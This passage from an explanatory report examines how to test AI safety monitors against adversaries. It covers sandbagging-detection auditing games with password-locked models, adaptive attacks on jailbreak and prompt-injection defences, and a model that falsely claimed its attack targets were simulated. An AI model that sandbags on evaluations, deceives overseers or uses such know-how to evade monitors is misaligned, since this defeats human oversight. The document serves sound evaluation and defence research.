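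I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R).

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y, in bits, and H(Y | R) is the uncertainty that remains after someone reads the reasoning R. If an answer is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, H(Y) is 1 bit. If the reasoning always lets a reader predict which with 90% confidence, 0.47 bits remain, and the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways, including one trained against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged reasoning, the method made it easier for monitors and probes to predict unsafe responses. Its effect on the largest models, and on models with a reason to hide something, is still unknown. The objective also rewards reasoning that predicts what a model will do, even if the stated reasons are false. For example, Mythos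 5's claim that its targets were simulated could score well, because an attack usually followed.

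## How strong a test adversary must be, and how to show it

A low miss rate is weak evidence that a monitor works unless the developer shows that the test adversary was strong. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, a study for AISI, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found that one monitor's measured miss rate depended heavily on how well they had prepared the test adversary.

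### Why a red-team model may show less than it can

Developers often use a language model as the adversary because large-scale testing with people is expensive. The model may refuse because it was trained to avoid causing harm, or it may accept the role and then hold back. It may also try its best with a prompt that explains the task badly, or keep repeating one idea. *Introducing MonitoringBench*, which presents a graded set of test cases for monitors, reports that its test models could propose strong ideas or carry them out, but not both at once.

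Poor elicitation can hide a trend as well as lower a score. In its early work on monitorability, METR found no convincing link between how long a task takes a person and how easy the task is to monitor. It suspects that its own set-up caused this, partly because it had done little to elicit the agents' capabilities. Better-elicited agents would probably use more complex strategies, and task length might then matter more.

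Suppose a developer runs 100 tests. The red-team model refuses in 40, makes a half-hearted attempt in 30 and does its best in 30. The monitor misses one of the half-hearted attempts and nine of the serious ones. If the developer counts every test, the miss rate is 10%. Without the refusals it is 17%, and for serious attempts alone it is 30%. Refusals are easy to spot and leave out, but leaving out the half-hearted attempts requires a way to tell whether the model is really trying.

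### Ten ways to catch a model that holds back

Researchers worry about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, mainly because a model could use it to hide dangerous abilities from evaluators. But a red-team model that sandbags would also spoil a test of a monitor, and it could do so without having planned to. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training a model to stop refusing explicitly could teach it to underperform quietly instead.

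Researchers tested detection methods in a game between two teams at AISI. A red team prepared five models, some of which scored well on certain tests only when the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers check that a model had the hidden ability. A blue team, which didn't know the passwords, tried to identify which models were sandbagging. The teams played a trial game with simple models and then a final game in which the red team tried hard to win.

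| | Trial game | Final game, before the blue team could train the models | Final game, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue team's time | 40 person-hours | 160 person-hours | 80 person-hours |
| Sandbaggers identified | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Harmless models wrongly suspected | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

After 160 hours, the blue team reported that only one model, Cedar, was fit to deploy. Cedar was a sandbagger. The team was 95% confident that another model, Yew, was sandbagging, although Yew was a copy of a small model that the team already had and knew to be harmless. The red team had only padded it to look bigger. (The team may have exaggerated its confidence, because the rules rewarded firm verdicts.)

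The researchers assessed ten methods, three of them only after the game, when everyone knew the answers. Those three have an asterisk.

| Method | What it involves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript analysis | Looking for mistakes that seem deliberate | Helped in the trial; later found nothing suspicious in Cedar and a lot in harmless models |
| Prompting | Trying many prompts to see whether scores jump | Unreliable, since harmless models often improved as much |
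| User personas | Having the model write the user's side of a conversation, in case it gives itself away | Sandbaggers incriminated themselves no more than harmless models |
| Deception probes | Scoring activations with probes trained on honest and dishonest statements | Correctly gave Cedar high scores, but harmless habits set them off too |
| Sandbagging probes* | Training probes on a model told to underperform | About as useful as deception probes |
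| Fuzzing* | Adding random noise to the model's weights to see whether scores rise | A small and inconsistent effect |
| Sparse autoencoders* | Splitting activations into features that people can interpret | Some suspicious features; the researchers disagree about whether they would have helped |
| Training on the same test | Training the model on one correct answer | Restored full performance in both sandbaggers, but improved some harmless models too |
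| Training on a different test | Checking whether an improvement spreads | Worked on Cedar, failed on a model that sandbagged on only one test |
| Anti-refusal training | Training the model to stop refusing requests | No improvement in any model |

The trial was a poor guide to the final game because the red team had made sandbaggers and harmless models harder to tell apart. It had trained the new sandbaggers to make the mistakes a weaker model would make. It had also given some harmless models odd habits, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning, so they looked more like sandbaggers.

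Fuzzing, which adds noise to a model, shows how misleading an easy test can be. It typically doubled the score of models that were merely told to underperform. For models trained to underperform, the best score under noise was on average 1.09 times the normal score on tests where they held back, and 1.04 times on tests where they didn't.

With ten models and a single blue team, the games are too small to estimate a miss rate for any method. Both sandbaggers in the final game also came from the same base model. But the result for training on the same test is encouraging for anyone preparing a red-team model. Using that training to detect sandbagging causes false alarms, because harmless models sometimes improve too, but this doesn't matter to a developer who only wants a stronger adversary.

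The difficulty is finding correct answers to train on. Taylor and colleagues used tests with clear solutions, and they expect trouble with open-ended work, where nobody may be able to write a good example answer. Playing the adversary is open-ended in this way. They also warn that it may be easier to elicit full performance from models with a password than from models that sandbag for reasons of their own. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that the promising methods need deeper access to a model than outside evaluators often get.

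### The precedent of image classifiers

Researchers in computer vision had trouble with weak test adversaries long before anyone monitored AI agents. An image classifier can mistake a cat for something else when the picture is changed in ways no person would notice, and a picture changed like this is called an adversarial example. Many researchers proposed defences and tested them by searching for adversarial examples. If the search found none, either the defence worked or the search was too weak.

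In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences from a leading conference. The designers of all nine had said they would hold even against an adversary with full access to the classifier. Seven relied on an effect that stopped the usual search from finding adversarial examples but didn't remove them. Using better searches, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. On their own, those six classified at most 9% of the altered images correctly. One of the two defences that didn't rely on the effect still classified 47% correctly, consistent with its designers' results.

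A year later, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) listed checks for spotting a weak test. Several have a natural counterpart for monitors.

| Check for image classifiers | Counterpart for a monitor |
|---|---|
| The adversary succeeds more often when it may change the image more | The red team succeeds more often when it has more attempts or more access |
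| With unlimited changes, it always succeeds | It almost always succeeds against a monitor that sees hardly anything |
| An adversary that knows the defence does at least as well as one that doesn't | A red team that has read the monitor's instructions does at least as well as one that hasn't |
| Random changes don't succeed where the adversary fails | Simple scripted misbehaviour doesn't get through where the red team's best attempts fail |
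| Doubling the length of the search doesn't help | Doubling the red team's preparation time doesn't help |
| The adversary defeats defences known to be broken | The red team defeats a monitor with a known blind spot |

The first and fifth checks concern different things, though they may seem to conflict. The first is about what the adversary is allowed to do, and more freedom should always help it. The fifth is about how thoroughly it has searched for attacks, and if its results are still improving, the search isn't finished.

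Failing a check is good evidence that a test is weak. Carlini and colleagues think some completely ineffective defences would pass every check, so passing them all proves little.

### What has happened since

Tests of defences against adversarial examples improved quickly, but the defences mostly remained breakable. In an adaptive test, the adversary adjusts to the particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then defeated all 13 recent defences they had chosen to examine, using well-known techniques, although almost all of these had been through adaptive tests. They chose the defences before knowing how well each would hold up, so the result doesn't come from selecting easy targets. Designers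 had often reused an adversary that others had adapted to an earlier defence, without changing it enough to suit their own.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to check whether a search for adversarial examples is strong enough to test a defence. The researchers altered a defended classifier slightly so that an adversarial example was certain to exist, then ran the defence designers' own search on it. If the search misses an example known to exist, its failure to find one in the original classifier is no evidence that none exist. The designers' search failed this check for 11 of 13 published defences. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

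Some defences include a detector that rejects suspicious images. If the detector rarely reacts to the altered problem, an adversary could pass the planted-hole test while ignoring the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore added a reverse version, in which the adversary has to find an example that the detector *does* flag. An adversary that passes both versions has evidently taken the detector into account. Red teams for AI monitors could take both tests too.

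Researchers have applied these lessons unevenly. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examines a defence whose published evaluation included no adaptive test and failed other checks from the 2019 list, such as when a 100-step search did worse than a one-step search. Correcting one line of code broke the defence.

The same thing has happened with language models. Their defences have to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its rules, and prompt injections, in which text the model reads contains hostile instructions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such defences, most of which had let almost no attacks through in their original tests. Most failed more than 90% of the time against stronger adversaries. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the defences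 that did best against fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time once the adversary could adapt.

These adversaries were people and programs attacking a model, whereas a monitor has to catch a model that misbehaves on its own initiative. Such a model may get no feedback and only one attempt, which would make it a weaker opponent than an adversary that can try hundreds of times. Still, fixed tests overestimated defences for both images and text, and there is no obvious reason why they would not overestimate monitors too.

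### What 300 trials without a miss can show

Suppose that a monitor catches the adversary in all of 300 trials. If its true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^300. The largest p that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. The 3/n rule for unflagged sessions is a shortcut for this calculation. One miss in 300 would raise the limit to 1.6%, and three would raise it to 2.6%.

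The calculation fails if the adversary reuses the same ideas. Suppose the 300 trials are 30 versions each of ten ideas, and the monitor catches either all versions of an idea or none. The developer then has only ten independent trials, and the limit rises to 26%. A study of human lie detection has the same problem when a thousand judges all watch the same liar.

Even with 300 separate ideas, the limit applies only to adversaries that choose their ideas in the same way. Suppose the monitor would miss two of 1,000 possible plans. An adversary that picks plans at random gets past it 0.2% of the time, and 300 trials have a 55% chance of producing no misses. The developer's claim of a miss rate below 1% is true for this adversary, but one that can work out which two plans succeed will get past the monitor every time.

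In a more extreme example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion random cases, so a million random trials have only a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An adversary that looks for the failure might find it quickly, which is why they use one even when nobody expects a real attack.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an adversary that learned from its earlier attempts to make language models reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Only a filter written in ordinary program code, which checked each response before the user saw it, held. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. If the attacks had been independent, that result would put the upper limit on the leak rate at 0.02%, but they built on one another, so the true limit is higher by an unknown amount. The way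 the filter works is at least as good a reason for confidence, because no wording can make the code skip its check. However, the filter presumably catches a secret only in the forms its programmers anticipated.

### Testing at several strengths

A single miss rate doesn't show how a monitor would perform against a slightly better adversary. Researchers working on image classifiers made the same criticism of results for a single limit on how much the adversary could change an image. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) proposed plotting attack success against the whole range of limits, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) also prefers such curves to single points.

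A developer testing a monitor could vary how long the red team prepares. In the example below, the threshold allows 1% false alarms, scores follow bell curves, and the separation d′ starts at 5 and falls by 0.5 with each fourfold increase in preparation. The miss rate is Φ(2.33 − d′). The developer tests up to 16 hours of preparation, and the last two rows show three ways the curve might continue.

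| Preparation | Progress continues | The red team runs out of ideas | The red team finds a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 4 hours | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 16 hours | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 64 hours | 12% | 4.7% | 99% |
| 256 hours | 25% | 4.7% | 99% |

The curve is far more informative than the first row, which alone would have suggested an excellent monitor. It also shows that the test isn't finished, because the miss rate is still climbing at 16 hours and so fails the check on preparation time. But all three columns are identical on everything the developer measured, so choosing between them takes some further reason, such as knowledge of what is limiting the red team. An early trend is a weak reason by itself because it may not continue. In the time-shift experiments, the escalation between bacteria and phages slowed after the first weeks.

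A proof can sometimes supply the reason. For certain image classifiers, researchers can prove that no change below a given size will alter the classifier's answer for a particular picture, however clever the adversary. Carlini and colleagues note that such a proof covers only the pictures it was made for and, when they wrote, only small changes.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on the lack of progress in this field, see little hope of similar guarantees for language models. The size of the change to each pixel is a natural measure of an adversary's freedom with an image, but text has no equivalent because any input might cause harm. They add that even the image problem remains largely unsolved after a decade.

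The horizontal axis of a monitor test is also hard to choose. Adversary strength could reasonably be measured by preparation time, number of attempts, the red-team model's ability or its knowledge of the monitor, and an adversary could be strong on one measure and weak on another. A developer who varied only preparation time would not learn how the monitor performs against a more able model. Plotting curves for several measures would be better than plotting just one, though each additional curve requires many more trials.

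### Too strong to be realistic, too weak to prove much

A developer whose monitor fails against a very strong red team can reply that no real model would have weeks to prepare or a copy of the monitor's instructions. If the monitor passes against a modest red team, a critic can reply that a better team might have beaten it. Both replies are often fair, as some invented figures show.

Suppose half of all monitors are adequate, meaning they would stop the deceivers they will actually face. Suppose also that a modest red team beats 2% of adequate monitors and 30% of inadequate ones, while a strong red team beats 60% of adequate monitors and 98% of inadequate ones.

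| Result of the test | Chance that the monitor is adequate |
|---|---|
| Modest red team wins | 6% |
| Modest red team loses | 58% |
| Strong red team wins | 38% |
| Strong red team loses | 95% |

Before the test, the chance that the monitor was good was 50%. A loss by a modest red team barely changes that chance, and a win by a strong one lowers it only somewhat. The test is more informative when a modest team wins or a strong team loses. A developer could start with a modest adversary, which may expose a bad monitor in an afternoon, and build a strong one only if the monitor survives.

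Security researchers have traditionally preferred to overestimate the adversary. They assume it knows everything about a system except a small secret such as a key, because designs leak and keys are easy to replace. Nasr and colleagues also assume it has plenty of computing power, because they consider a defence insecure if a few days of computing can break it. These assumptions are sensible for human attackers but harder to defend for an AI model that has never seen the monitor and can't practise against it.

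It isn't always clear which assumptions about a test adversary are cautious. The auditing games were probably too hard a test in one respect and too easy in another. The red team could train sandbagging directly into its models, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing. Taylor and colleagues call this assumption "likely over-conservative" for current systems. A real sandbagger might have to plan, and its plans could reveal the sandbagging. But it might also adapt when someone tried to elicit its abilities, which the models in the games could not do.

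Arguments about whether a red team was realistic are more productive when they address one advantage at a time. For example, if the red team had read the monitor's instructions, the developer can repeat the test with a team that hasn't. If the miss rate hardly changes, that advantage didn't cause the failure, and the developer can no longer use it to dismiss the result.

### What developers report

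Outsiders can't argue about whether a test adversary was strong enough if they don't know what it was. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines what companies disclose about monitors that review their internal agents' work after it is finished. It identifies only two companies that have published anything, Anthropic and OpenAI. Both use synthetic attacks, and GovAI concludes that outsiders can't judge from either company's reports how well its monitoring works overall.

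Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the synthetic attacks, but not how many of those cases reach a human reviewer after later filters. That number could be much lower. For example, if a monitor flags 95% of attacks, later filters keep 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 90% of the attacks they see, then reviewers catch 68% of all attacks. If the system also covers only 90% of the agents' work, the figure falls to 62%. OpenAI's evidence is the comparison with cases that employees reported, which GovAI also considers weak.

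GovAI recommends that companies report:

- the share of their models' output that they monitor, for each type of deployment;
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review;
- the share of those that reviewers escalate;
- the delay between an attack and its detection.

Its fifth recommendation is that synthetic attacks should resemble those a real misaligned model might make, because otherwise the second and third figures mean little. This recommendation is the hardest to satisfy, since nobody has a collection of real attacks to compare the synthetic ones with.

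*What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) describes a proposal that partly avoids this problem. One group of participants at the workshop, held in February 2026, suggested training models specifically to defeat a monitor and then calling the monitor "X-robust", where X describes the adversary, instead of saying that it passed or failed. For example, a developer might report that a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate caught all 300 attempts, based on 60 different plans, by a named model that four people had spent 160 hours preparing. Readers could then decide whether the models they worry about are stronger than that adversary.

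The roughly 25 researchers at the workshop also voted on standards for evaluating methods that detect deception. Twelve of 15 considered it essential to document how well a method transfers to new kinds of data. Only five considered it essential to test the method on models of different ability, though the other ten thought it desirable. Another group rated simple collections of instructed lies poorly, as too easy or too unrealistic to be informative. Its favourite idea was a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret task and the other tries to catch it.

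The participants were much less willing to require tests of what happens when someone trains a model against the detector. Two of the 16 considered such tests essential, five thought them desirable and nine wanted to drop the principle, making it the only one of the 15 principles that a majority rejected. Carlini and colleagues had called adaptive testing the most important part of any paper on a defence. The two positions only partly conflict, because training against a detector is a particularly demanding kind of adaptive test, and several participants saw it as a research project of its own. One suggestion was to require only that a paper state whether its authors claim the method is safe to train against.
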